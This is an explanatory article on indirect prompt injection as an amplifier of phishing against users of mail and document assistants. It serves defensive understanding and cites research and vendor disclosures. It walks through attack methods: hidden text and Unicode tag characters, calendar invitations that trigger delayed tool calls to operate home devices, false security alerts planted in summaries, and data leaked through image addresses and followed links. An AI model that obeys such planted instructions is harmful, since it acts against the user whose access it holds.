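# Prompt injection as an amplifier of phishing and malware against people who use AI assistants

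## How assistants read mail and documents, and how instructions get in

Prompt injection means planting instructions in text that an AI language model will process, so that the model does what the planter wants instead of what the user wants. It became a problem for ordinary computer users when software companies connected language models to mailboxes, calendars and document stores. An assistant is a product built on a language model that reads a user's mail, documents or web pages and may also act for the user. It reads a lot of text written by strangers, some of them criminals who already send fraudulent mail for a living. Their usual methods are the baseline for judging how much danger prompt injection adds.

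### What ordinary fraud needs from its victim

Phishing is fraud by deceptive message. *Phishing* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' techniques maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, defines it as "electronically delivered social engineering". The sender poses as someone the recipient trusts and supplies a link or an attachment. Often the sender wants a password, and MITRE covers that variant in a separate entry, *Phishing for Information*. Spear phishing targets a chosen person, company or industry. Either way, the attacker needs someone to believe the message is genuine and then click the link, open the attachment or type in the information.

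Business email compromise can work without links or attachments. The fraudster poses as an executive or a supplier, often using a real account they have broken into, and asks for a payment or announces a new bank account. Because the victim's mistake is to move money on the basis of an email, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) advises people in *Business Email Compromise (BEC)* to confirm any change of account details through a second channel. IC3 put losses for 2025 at $3 billion, second only to investment fraud at $8.6 billion.

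Malware is software that works against the owner of the computer it runs on, for instance by stealing passwords or giving an outsider remote control. Some malware gets in through flaws in other programs without anyone's help, but much of what arrives by mail needs a person to start it. MITRE's *User Execution* (2018) lists the ways attackers get people to do this. The classic method is to get someone to open a malicious document. Criminals have also spread a program called Lumma Stealer through a fake "are you human?" test that told visitors to paste in a command and run it.

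A malicious message normally does harm only if a person acts on it, so staff training and call-back rules for payments are designed to influence what that person does. An AI assistant also reads the same mail, but staff training doesn't affect how it responds.

### One request, from question to answer

Suppose a user types "summarise this morning's mail" into Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Word and Microsoft's other office programs. The language model does not contain the user's mail, so Copilot must first search the user's data and copy what it finds into the model's input. This step is called retrieval, or "grounding" in Microsoft's documentation. Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt?* lists emails, files, chats, meetings, the web and the user's attachments as sources. Competing products differ in detail but work in much the same way.

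Copilot retrieves only what the user already has permission to open. This stops an employee from using the assistant to read a colleague's salary file, but it doesn't filter content by who wrote it. Copilot can retrieve a stranger's email as soon as it reaches the inbox, just as it can retrieve the user's own files.

The model then receives one long text containing the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the morning's messages, including the stranger's email. It continues this text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Usually the continuation is the summary the user wanted.

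The model's output can also be a tool call. A tool is a function that the assistant can call, such as searching mail, sending a message, opening a page or running a program. The model writes the tool's name and the details it needs (for an email, the recipient and the text). The surrounding software then carries out the call and adds the result to the text the model is processing. The danger comes from the software acting on what the model writes, since the model itself only produces text.

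Copilot in Outlook can archive, delete and move messages and create inbox rules, according to Microsoft's help pages. In March 2026 Microsoft began giving early-access customers a version that can draft and send an email from a request in the chat, with a final review of the draft before it is sent. An assistant's privileges are everything it may read or do because the user has signed it in, and the value of an injection to a criminal depends mostly on them.

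A stranger's email reaches the model when the assistant retrieves it. The stranger needs the user's address, and the user has to make a request that happens to fetch the message. Sometimes even the request is unnecessary. *Frequently asked questions about Copilot in Outlook* explains that Copilot can review emails as they arrive and give each one a priority with a reason, so the model may process a message that the user never opens. Tool calls can bring in more outside text, since a search can turn up an old document from an outsider and an opened web page can contain anything.

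### Instructions and data in one stream

A human secretary who found "forward all invoices to this address" in a stranger's letter would just find the letter odd. Why doesn't a model treat an email with the same instruction as material to summarise?

Developers try to mark who is speaking by wrapping each part of the input in role tags, which label text as the user's words, a tool's output, and so on. They then train the model to follow the user and to treat tool output, where retrieved content often appears, only as information. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined whether the model's internal activity preserves these labels. They wrapped each passage of neutral web text in every kind of tag in turn and trained a simple classifier (a "probe") to identify the tag from that activity. Because the passages were the same under every tag, the probe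 could learn only the effect of the tag.

The researchers then put tool tags around real user messages, which is roughly how a command planted in an email would appear to an assistant. If the models relied on the tags, the probe should have reported tool output. Instead, the models relied more on how the text sounded, and across four models the probe gave "user" a probability of 76 to 88 per cent and "tool" at most 20 per cent.

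This internal misreading correlates with the attack's success. Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 trials in which a web page contained a planted command to send off a private file, framed in many different ways. The attack worked 2 per cent of the time when the command registered as least user-like and 70 per cent of the time when it registered as most user-like.

The probed models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and the largest commercial systems may maintain the boundary better. A weak boundary also does not mean that a model obeys whatever it reads. In another of the paper's tests, most models ignored a plain planted command nearly every time. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the models remembering common attacks from training and refusing them. If that is right, it would explain why models with near-perfect scores on standard tests still fail when human testers keep trying new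 wordings.

### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

The weakness is older than mail assistants. On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, was asked to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to ignore the task and produce a joke phrase, and GPT-3 produced the phrase. It did so again after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain such tricks. The next day, the software developer Simon Willison proposed calling the problem prompt injection, after a well-known attack on databases (*Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, 2022).

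Programs query databases in a language called SQL. A carelessly written website builds its query by inserting whatever a visitor types into a ready-made command, such as "find the user named ...". If a visitor types a name followed by another command, say to delete the table, the database runs both. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the database a command with a gap in it and supplies the visitor's text separately, and the database never interprets that text as a command.

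Willison at first hoped for something similar, with one slot for instructions and another for data. A reader replied that one OpenAI model already had both slots, and that injections in the data slot still worked. By April 2023 Willison had added a note that the idea looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the models of the time. Four days after coining the term, Willison had already admitted in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* to knowing how to beat SQL injection but having no reliable way to beat prompt injection.

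In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published a fuller version of the argument, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, considers the comparison dangerous because security professionals who hear "injection" expect a familiar kind of fix. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because a database engine handles commands and values differently, so developers can enforce that distinction. A language model only predicts the next token and has no such distinction built in. Developers can try to add one by training the model to favour the user's instructions or by labelling the data as data, but these measures only make an attack less likely, without removing the vulnerability.

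David C prefers to compare prompt injection to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program with high privileges that is tricked into acting for someone with lower privileges. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", whose owners have to plan for the risk that remains. This is a judgement about present models, not a proof that no future design could do better, and David C writes that prompt injection "may never" have a complete fix. Still, the results of Ye and colleagues point the same way. Tags are the nearest thing that models have to a separate slot for data, and they made little difference inside the models that the team probed.

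In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) object to the comparison on other grounds. A prompt injection can affect whatever the application has permission to access, whereas an SQL injection typically harms a database. Prompt injection is also less reliable for the attacker, since the same text may work on one attempt and fail on the next. They agree that both attacks arise from mixing trusted instructions with untrusted input. Willison's analogy was sound about that shared cause, but it misleads people about the cure and the likely damage.

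### The user as victim

Goodside used direct prompt injection, in which the attacker is the user and types the trick into the model. In 2022, these attacks usually just embarrassed companies. For example, after a recruitment start-up launched a Twitter bot built on GPT-3, strangers soon got it to tweet about overthrowing the president.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) describes indirect prompt injection, in which the user is the victim rather than the attacker. The attacker, who never interacts with the assistant directly, leaves instructions in an email, a document or a web page, and the user's assistant retrieves them. To test this, the researchers built an assistant on OpenAI's models with tools for searching the web, reading and sending email, looking through an address book and keeping notes. They gave it only prepared content, so no real mailbox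 was at risk. They also attacked Microsoft's Bing Chat, a live product that could read whatever page the user had open in the browser.

The planted instructions steered both. In most cases they stayed in effect for the rest of the conversation, and Bing Chat followed some that it would have blocked if the user had typed them. In one demonstration, the planted text gave Bing Chat the goal of convincing the user that they had won a gift card and must verify their account to claim it. The text didn't specify how to persuade the user, but Bing Chat urged them to hurry because the offer would soon expire. The phishing message came from the user's own assistant, so the user saw no suspicious sender.

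Greshake and colleagues showed that such attacks were possible on systems from early 2023, but did not measure how often they happened. Their description of the threat has stayed relevant longer than the specific attacks they demonstrated.

Brodt and colleagues distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking, though people often use the terms as synonyms. Prompt injection gets an attacker's instructions into the model's input, while jailbreaking gets a model to do something it was trained to refuse, such as explaining how to build a bomb. A user can jailbreak a chatbot with no third party involved, and an injection may contain a jailbreak. But an injection needs no jailbreak if it asks only for things the model would do anyway. This case matters most for a mail assistant, because its job includes tasks like finding an invoice or forwarding a message. Such a request is wrong only because an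 attacker made it, and an assistant that refused all such requests would be useless.

### Hidden text, and text in plain sight

An attacker who writes instructions for the model has good reason to hide them from the user. Mail programs and browsers show people a formatted page, while the assistant may work from the underlying text. An attacker can hide a passage from the user by setting it in the same colour as its background. Greshake and colleagues put their instructions for Bing Chat in comments in a page's source code, which browsers do not display. David C gives the example of a job applicant who adds invisible text to a CV, instructing the model that scores it to approve the candidate for interview.

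Attackers can hide instructions in characters that readers can't see. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes a block of "tag" characters that duplicates the English alphabet, digits and punctuation, and most fonts draw nothing for them. A model that receives the raw text can decode these characters and may follow the instructions they spell out. Microsoft explained this in September 2026 in an account of phishers who had used the same characters for a different purpose, to get words past mail filters. Attackers can also place instructions in pictures or sound for models that accept those inputs.

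Attackers don't have to conceal their instructions in these ways. People ask for summaries to avoid reading whole documents, so a paragraph in ordinary visible text near the end of a long attachment has a fair chance of being read only by the model. The same is true of an email that the assistant sorts before the user opens it. Users can also bring in the instructions themselves. Greshake and colleagues describe an attack in which a malicious website adds a prompt to any passage a visitor copies, and the visitor then pastes both into a chatbot. Stripping out invisible characters is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't remove instructions written in visible text.

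## What an attacker gains from an assistant that holds the user's access

A criminal gains little by steering an assistant that can only answer questions about one document. But if the assistant can search ten years of mail and send messages in the user's name, the criminal gets some use of that access without learning the user's password.

### What the attacker has to work with

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025), a study of Google's Gemini assistants, assumes an attacker who knows the victim's email address and can send an email, share a file or issue a calendar invitation. The attacker needs no password, no malware on the victim's computer and no expertise in attacking machine-learning systems. The paper considers more than professional criminals, and its examples include a boss or spouse who wants to know where someone is and a burglar who wants a window opened.

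An attacker who sends instructions by email can't see the user's mailbox, doesn't know what the user will ask the assistant, and may not find out if the attempt fails. They also can't reword the email after sending it, whereas a fraudster on the phone can change the story when the victim hesitates. But anyone can open an account with the same assistant and test the wording there until it works.

Any text that an outsider can influence is a possible entry point, and even a plain text file is enough, according to Microsoft (2025). Calendar invitations are convenient for attackers because Google Calendar can add a stranger's invitation before the recipient responds. Users can restrict this to known senders. Nassi and colleagues expect most people to keep the default setting, though they give no figures. They also point out that a spouse or colleague is a known sender.

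The user triggers the attack by asking a routine question, such as what is on the calendar this week. Nassi and colleagues call this a "1/2-click" attack, because it requires an action from the victim, but one the victim already takes several times a day. They also warn of zero-click versions against software that runs a model on each message as it arrives, such as Apple's notification summaries.

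An assistant that follows injected instructions acts with the user's access permissions, which usually cover far more data than the user would send to a stranger. To steal any of it, the attacker also needs a way to get the data out. One way is to have the assistant's answer include an image address that points to the attacker's server and contains the stolen text. When the user's browser tries to load the image, it sends that address to the server. A link can carry data in the same way, but only if the user clicks it. An assistant with tools may be able to email the data or write it to a public page. Microsoft also describes covert channels, in which the attacker learns a single yes or no from whether the assistant called a tool.

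An attacker can extract useful information even through a narrow channel. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul got around a restriction in Anthropic's assistant, Claude. Claude's page-reading tool could not open web addresses that the model had composed, but it could open links on pages it had already visited. Paul built a site with links for the letters of the alphabet, and Claude spelled out the user's name, home city and employer by following one link after another. Anthropic has since closed the gap.

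### The confused deputy

The idea of a confused deputy comes from an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes the company's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so it had permission to write there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to save some optional output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the file.

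According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler held authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and could not specify which one it was using. Hardy favours a fix called a capability, which combines the name of a file with permission to use it. The user would have needed to supply a capability for the billing file to direct output there, and did not have one.

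A mail assistant is in a similar position to the compiler. A stranger who sends an email is only allowed to put text in the inbox. The assistant can read the rest of the mailbox, and the software behind its tools checks only whether the user has permission. If the model turns the stranger's text into a tool call, the check succeeds.

Hardy's remedy is harder to apply to a language model, because a developer can't attach the right authority to a tool call without knowing whose request the call serves. Tymshare's programmers knew which file name came from the user and which they had built in, and only lacked a way to tell the operating system. A language model receives all its input in one stream, and the experiments by Ye and colleagues suggest that it may treat a stranger's words as the user's.

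David C therefore advises designers to assume that an injection could do as much damage as an attacker with direct access to the assistant's tools. This is an upper limit, since the assistant still has to retrieve the instruction and obey it. But a company can estimate this limit before anyone has found a successful attack, because it knows which tools it has connected.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) likens an assistant to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds and has to deal with customers who lie. Its example of an attack is an email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that reads like a colleague's follow-up about a restructuring project. The email lists tasks and claims that the assistant is authorised to submit an employee's details to a compliance system. Business email compromise targets accounts staff in the same way, with a plausible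 request and a claim that someone has already approved it.

### The lethal trifecta, tried on three kinds of assistant

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, proposes a quicker test for the risk of data theft. An assistant is vulnerable if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An ordinary mailbox supplies the first two. *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, makes this point about Microsoft 365 Copilot and concludes that a company can realistically control only the third. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found such leaks since April 2023. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took, which left the models as open to planted instructions as before.

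An assistant that only summarises mail reads the whole mailbox, including messages from strangers, and its only output is text on the user's screen. That text can still carry data out if the window that displays it loads images or shows links, as Willison explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, about a leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

According to the trifecta, removing images and links should keep the data where it is, which seems right. An attacker could still exploit the user's trust in the summary by changing what it says, for instance by adding a false warning about the user's bank account. Neither concept handles this case well, because no data leaves and the assistant uses only the permissions the user intended it to use.

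When an assistant only drafts replies, the user decides whether to send them. If a stranger's email causes the assistant to draft a reply that includes a confidential figure from another message, the only safeguard against a leak is that the user reads the draft before sending it.

The strength of that barrier depends on the reader. In a test that Willison reported in August 2026, 1,053 paid developers were using a coding assistant when a clearly dangerous command appeared among its requests for approval. Only 13.6 per cent refused it. People may read an email more carefully than a technical command, since it goes out under their own name, but they may still miss one changed digit in a bank account number.

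An assistant that sends mail on its own has all three ingredients. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a hypothetical "Email-Bot" that reads new messages, searches the mailbox and sends replies. A single spam email could make it collect private messages and forward them to the attacker. The attacker could also use the bot to send phishing links to the user's friends without stealing anything from the mailbox. The trifecta does not cover this attack because, as Willison (2025) acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers*, it applies only to data theft. Meta's version is broader because its third property includes any ability to change something, such as deleting a calendar entry.

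Limiting where an assistant can send mail does not always prevent data leaks. In May 2026 Willison reported that Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft assistant, could email the user's own inbox without approval. These emails could contain images from outside servers, so data could leak when the user opened a message. The leaked data could include links for downloading the user's files without signing in.

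### What an assistant adds to ordinary phishing

Phishing already steals data and money from people who do not use an assistant. An assistant amplifies an attack to the extent that a message harms the user more than it would have if they had read their mail without one. This can happen in five ways, and an attack may involve only one of them.

An attack through the assistant may need no human mistake, only a routine request such as one for a summary.

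The attacker may also be able to use the assistant to act with the user's authority, for example to search the victim's mail. If the assistant can send messages too, a phishing email to the victim's colleagues will come from the victim's real account and, as Microsoft notes, pass the standard checks for forged senders. Criminals already do this with stolen passwords, which are often more useful to them because they can look around the account and decide what to do next. An injection limits them to actions that the assistant's tools allow and, in a simple attack, to those they planned in advance.

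Sometimes the attacker exploits the user's trust in the assistant. Nassi and colleagues argue that people may be more willing to enter card details on a website if Google's assistant recommends it than if the link comes in an email or text message. This is plausible, but they did not test it on users. The victim still has to make a mistake, which the assistant only makes more likely.

The other two effects require the instruction to persist beyond the first conversation or spread beyond the first mailbox. A phishing email has usually failed if the victim deletes it, but an instruction saved in an assistant's memory can affect later conversations. An assistant that sends messages can also spread an instruction to other people's assistants. Brodt and colleagues treat persistence and spread as separate stages of an attack, and note that attackers may skip stages. Criminals can already achieve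 both with a stolen account, but with prompt injection the assistant could do the work without anyone signing in to the account.

### An invented campaign in numbers

A small calculation can show how much the first of these effects, the lack of a human mistake, would matter. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose a criminal sends 1,000 phishing emails, 60 per cent get past the filters, 5 per cent of the people who receive one click on the link, and half of those give away their credentials:

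1,000 × 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 15 victims

The criminal then adds an instruction for AI assistants to the same email. Of the 600 people who receive it, 30 per cent have an assistant capable of doing something harmful. The assistant retrieves the email in half of these cases. It obeys the instruction at a rate *q*, and the surrounding software permits the action half the time:

1,000 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 × *q* × 0.5 = 45*q* victims

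An email with both lures claims about 15 + 45*q* victims, which is 1 + 3*q* times as many as ordinary phishing alone. If assistants obey 2 per cent of the time (*q* = 0.02), the criminal gains about one extra victim, and the total is 1.06 times as large. If they obey half the time (*q* = 0.5), the criminal gains 22 or 23 extra victims, and the total is 2.5 times as large. The two lures produce the same number of victims when *q* is one third.

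Test results vary widely on how often assistants obey injected instructions. The email in OpenAI's example worked 50 per cent of the time in testing, with a user request that suited it. Willison reports a July 2026 test of coding assistants in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models.

The number of emails and the delivery rate cancel out of the factor, so a bigger campaign has more victims but the same amplification. A lower success rate for ordinary phishing raises the factor. If well-trained staff click only 1 per cent of the time, the ordinary route yields 3 victims instead of 15, while the assistant route still yields 45*q*. With *q* at 0.02, the factor rises from 1.06 to 1.3. Training leaves far fewer victims in total, but a larger share of them are people whom training could not have helped.

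The sum double-counts anyone who falls for both lures. If the two kinds of failure are unrelated, this affects only about 1.1*q* people, too few to matter here.

Differences in harm matter much more. A stolen password can open a whole account, while a successful injection may reveal only the titles of a few meetings. If each victim attacked through an assistant suffers a tenth of the harm of an ordinary victim, assistants that obey half of the injections add 15 per cent to the total harm, compared with 150 per cent if the harms were equal. An injection can also do more harm than a stolen password if the assistant forwards a document that the criminal would never have found by hand.

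The calculation also ignores assistants that warn their users about phishing. If the assistants in this example prevented half of their own users' mistakes, ordinary victims would fall from 15 to 12.75, because 30 per cent of recipients have an assistant. At an obey rate below 5 per cent, the assistants would prevent more cases than they cause. Whether assistants amplify phishing therefore depends on both how often they obey it and how well they detect it.

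### From a calendar invitation to an open window

Nassi and colleagues looked for these effects by attacking Gemini's web application, its mobile app and Google Assistant, all of which are in everyday use. They used only their own accounts and reported the results to Google in February 2025.

Gemini divided its work among several components, which the researchers call agents. A central model, the orchestrator, responded to the user and planned what to do. It called a calendar agent to look up events, a Gmail agent to read mail, and a Google Home agent to control lights, heating and other household devices. Google had designed the system so that only the orchestrator could start an agent, and each agent shared only its final output with the orchestrator. These restrictions should have prevented a calendar agent that read a malicious invitation from operating anything in the house.

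The researchers got around this through the agent's output. They put an instruction in the title of an invitation. When the user asked about upcoming events, the calendar agent fetched the titles and included them in its answer, which passed the attacker's text to the orchestrator. The instruction was to be carried out only after the user said something ordinary, such as a word of thanks. When the user thanked Gemini for reading out the calendar, the orchestrator used the Google Home agent to open a window in the apartment.

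This technique is called delayed tool invocation. Some assistants settle on a plan before they read outside content, so that the content can't add steps to it. Brodt and colleagues explain that a delayed instruction avoids this defence because it takes effect in a later turn, when the assistant is responding to a genuine new message from the user. Embrace The Red used the same method on Microsoft 365 Copilot, where the user's answer to a harmless question triggered a planted instruction to change the assistant's memory. Microsoft reported that flaw fixed in December 2025. The delay also makes the attack harder for the victim to understand, since few people would connect a window opening with a meeting invitation they had asked about earlier.

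The study describes 14 attacks and sorts them into five classes:

- Short-term context poisoning affects only the current conversation. Gemini read out abuse in place of the user's schedule, or recommended an investment and supplied a link.
- Long-term memory poisoning stores an instruction in the information that Gemini saves about the user.
- Tool misuse stays within the agent that read the planted text. The calendar agent, for example, deleted an event.
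- Automatic agent invocation crosses from one agent to another, as in the attacks on the windows, the boiler and the lights.
- Automatic app invocation starts other programs on the user's phone, and worked only on Android. Gemini joined a Zoom call that streamed the user's video, and opened web pages that revealed the phone's approximate location or the titles of six meetings.

Nassi and colleagues carried out 11 of the 14 attacks directly, and the evidence for the other three is weaker. For disinformation stored in memory, they rely on an earlier demonstration by Rehberger. For phishing, they reason that the investment link could just as well lead to a fake login page. They also describe a worm that would steal a user's contacts and mail itself to them, but they did not release or run one.

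### How the researchers rated the risk

Nassi and colleagues rated the attacks by adapting ISO/SAE 21434, a standard for assessing cyber risk in cars. They scored each attack's impact on the user's finances, daily activities, safety and privacy, and kept the worst score. They based likelihood on the average of six scores from 0 to 3, for equipment, expertise, opportunity, prior knowledge, preparation time and how much the user has to do. They then used a grid to combine impact and likelihood into a rating from very low to critical.

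Most of the attacks needed a laptop, the skills of a computing graduate, the victim's email address, less than a day's preparation and a routine question from the user. Under the paper's definitions, these requirements have an average score of 2.5, just above the 2.4 at which an attack counts as "very likely". Phishing was rated "likely" because the victim still has to type in the details the attacker wants to steal.

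| Attack | Rating without defences | Rating with the researchers' proposed defences |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing emails, streaming the user's video, opening windows, worm | Critical | Medium |
| Stealing meeting details, phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Abusive content, switching on the boiler, switching lights, locating the user | High | Low |
| Spam, deleting events, downloading a file | Medium | Very low |
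| Disinformation | Low | Very low |

The paper reports that 73 per cent of the threats pose a high to critical risk. Ten of the 14 attacks, or 71 per cent, qualify. The higher figure fits 11 out of 15, with the Zoom attack counted twice because the researchers delivered it by both invitation and email.

Neither percentage measures the obey rate, because all six likelihood scores concern how easy an attack is to attempt. An attack that takes five minutes to prepare and fails 99 times in 100 could still count as "very likely". The researchers' videos of successful attacks show that Gemini could obey, but they don't give a value of *q* for the calculation above. The assessment also covers only the risk to a private individual. The results might be quite different for a company's accounts department, where a single false invoice can cost far more than the $10,000 at which the researchers' financial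 scale ends.

### Google's response and a later calendar attack

Google asked for 90 days to develop defences before publication. In a statement included in the paper, Google says it added more requests for confirmation before sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses, and classifiers to detect planted instructions. It tested these by rerunning the researchers' original prompts and many variations. Google calls the attack techniques "theoretical" in its statement, but Nassi and colleagues had carried them out on a live product, though only against themselves.

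The paper's second set of ratings estimates the effect of a combination of defences that the researchers proposed, not the effect of Google's changes. These defences include user confirmation, stricter separation of agents and a comparison of what the assistant does with and without the outside content. The researchers assumed that an attacker would then need advanced AI skills, a cluster of specialised processors, inside knowledge of the defences and several months of preparation.

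These assumptions give an average likelihood score of 1.17, just below the 1.2 at which "unlikely" becomes "moderately likely". If preparation took less than a month instead of several months, the score would be 1.33, and all six attacks now rated medium would return to high on the researchers' grid. The improvement in the table therefore depends on a guess about how hard it would be for a determined attacker to get through.

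The security writer Bruce Schneier was less optimistic. Commenting on the study in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* (2025), he wrote that there are endless possible injections and "no way to block them as a class".

A new attack on Gemini through calendar invitations became public in January 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Miggo had placed a carefully worded instruction in an invitation's description. Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026) reports that when the user asked about their schedule, Gemini replied that the time was free and also created a new event with a summary of the user's private meetings in its description. In many company calendars, the attacker could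 see the new event and read the summary.

Google confirmed the flaw and mitigated it. Stricter handling of web addresses could not have stopped this attack, because the data never left through a web address. Gemini also created the event without further action from the user, so any confirmation step Google had added evidently did not apply. Google's defences differed from those Nassi and colleagues had modelled, so the case doesn't directly refute their lower ratings. But Miggo got past the defences of a major product with an instruction in ordinary language, which makes the assumption about processor clusters look optimistic.

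## False warnings planted in AI summaries

An assistant that only summarises mail can still show the user an attacker's words, laid out like the rest of its answer, even though it can't open a window or forward a file. Researchers have done this with the summary features of Gmail, Outlook, Teams and ChatGPT. In each case, the attacker needs the user to call a number, click a link or believe a false figure.

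### A warning about a stolen password

*Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes an attack on the "Summarize this email" button that Google's Gemini adds to Gmail. Mozilla's 0DIN programme, which collects reports of flaws in AI products, published it in July 2025. The attacker writes an ordinary email and adds an instruction for Gemini to end its summary with a warning that the user's Gmail password has been compromised, followed by a phone number. The instruction is in white text of zero size, which Gmail displays as blank space. A recipient who clicks the button sees the warning under the summary, as if Google had issued it. If the recipient calls the number, whoever answers can ask for the password.

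The email needs no link or attachment, so a filter that inspects those finds nothing. A victim who calls the phone number also speaks directly to the fraudster, who can adjust the story during the call.

A label made the hidden text look like an order from an administrator, and Figueroa thinks Gemini gave the text priority for that reason. This would fit the finding of Ye and colleagues that models identify who is speaking partly by how the text sounds. But Figueroa does not compare the attack with an unlabelled version or give a success rate, so the report shows only that the attack could work.

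Researchers had reported similar attacks on Gemini in 2024, and Google had already published defences against them. According to Tom's Guide, a Google spokesperson told Bleeping Computer that the company was still putting some of these defences in place and had seen no evidence of anyone manipulating Gemini in this way. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the security company Barracuda had found hidden instructions for AI assistants in real phishing emails.

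A criminal who wants to use a link instead of a phone number can have the assistant assemble the link from pieces in the email, as Immersive Labs (2025) demonstrated. The mail scanner can check only the pieces, because the complete link first appears in the assistant's answer.

An attacker can also make the assistant defend a phishing email that the user can see. Insinuator's *Stealing Emails via Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a test on Shortwave, a mail program with a built-in assistant. Hidden text in the email led the assistant to argue that the message was genuine and to display its links as if they went to Shortwave's own website. Asking the assistant for a second opinion would therefore put a cautious user at greater risk.

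Another variant adapts "ClickFix", a type of trick that gets people to paste and run a malicious command, like the fake test that spread Lumma Stealer. iTnews' *AI summarisers open to 'ClickFix' social engineering attacks* covers a proposal by the security company CloudSEK for making the instruction to run the command appear in an AI summary. Hidden text repeats the instruction dozens of times to crowd out the visible content.

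### One assistant, three sets of results

Microsoft offers several ways to have Copilot summarise an email, and some resist prompt injection better than others. *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, by the security company Permiso, compares three: the "Summarize" button above a message in Outlook, the Copilot chat pane beside it, and Copilot in Teams. Permiso's researchers first tried a short email that told Copilot to add a nonsense phrase to its answer. Copilot flagged the email and refused to summarise it.

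The researchers then put the instruction at the end of a longer, ordinary-looking business email. Outlook's button sometimes gave a normal summary and sometimes included fragments of the planted text. The chat pane usually ignored or refused the instruction, but followed it in some mail programs. Teams was the easiest to steer and added the attacker's text to the end of a normal summary. In another demonstration, the researchers replaced the nonsense phrase with a security alert about an unrecognised sign-in and a link for "securing" the account.

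Permiso doesn't say how many attempts this ranking is based on, so the order is more reliable than any estimate of the gaps. Even so, a company that tries an injection in Outlook and gets a refusal has learned little about Teams. The attacker doesn't have to know which one a particular victim uses, because some recipients of a large mailing will probably use the weaker one.

In one test, the planted text also told Copilot to look up the user's recent Teams messages with a colleague and include them in the link. Copilot responded that it would search for the messages, and Permiso reports cases in which internal content ended up in the link. A user who clicked would send that content to the attacker before typing anything. In ordinary password phishing, a click usually just opens a fake login page, where the victim can still notice that something is wrong. Permiso cautions that theft isn't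 guaranteed, since it depends on what Copilot can retrieve and whether the company's link scanning intervenes.

Microsoft received the report on 23 January 2026 and reproduced the problem within five days. It finished distributing fixes on 11 March and published the flaw the next day as CVE-2026-26133, its number in the public register of software vulnerabilities.

### Web pages and OpenAI's response

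In May 2026 Permiso's *ChatGPhish* showed that an attacker could plant a false alert without sending any email. The researchers added instructions to a project's description on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They then used a menu command in the Firefox browser to send the page to ChatGPT for a summary. ChatGPT summarised the project, then told the user that a new device had been added to their account and gave a link to the researchers' site. The answer did not indicate that the notice came from the page. The researchers got the same result with a page they hosted themselves.

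Permiso attributes the problem to the ChatGPT website, not to Firefox or GitHub. The site made links from the summarised page clickable in its answer and loaded the page's images automatically. Loading an image from the attacker's server therefore showed the attacker the user's IP address, browser type and the time of the answer. The image could also be a QR code. Scanning it with a phone opens the link there instead of on the computer, where a password manager might have detected the wrong domain.

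A web page doesn't have to pass a spam filter, which Permiso presents as an advantage over email for the attacker. But an attacker can send an email to a chosen person, whereas a page only works if somebody visits it and asks for a summary. A popular page is therefore more useful for indiscriminate fraud than for an attack on one company's accounts department, unless the attacker can also lure the right employee to it.

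OpenAI handled the report less smoothly than Microsoft had. Permiso submitted it on 29 April through Bugcrowd, a service that manages vulnerability reports for companies. OpenAI replied the next day that it couldn't reproduce the problem from the details supplied. Permiso sent a fuller version on 1 May, which was first marked "Not Applicable" and later "duplicate", meaning that someone had already reported the issue. Permiso wrote again on 7 May to ask about the wider consequences, and published on 29 May.

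If the "duplicate" label was right, the problem was already in OpenAI's queue when that fuller report arrived. According to CloudEagle's *ChatGPhish* (2026), The Register reproduced the attack on the day of publication. eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026) reported that OpenAI appeared not to have fixed the problem two days later.

### A summary with the wrong invoice

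Unlike a false security alert, a wrong number in an otherwise dull summary does not look like something that staff training covers. The security company Forcepoint has examined this kind of attack. Kumar's *PromptSpy* describes a simulator in which a chain of AI components writes a personalised email that a person and an AI assistant each read. The person sees only the visible message, while the assistant may also process hidden text. Kumar calls the attack a concept and gives no measurements.

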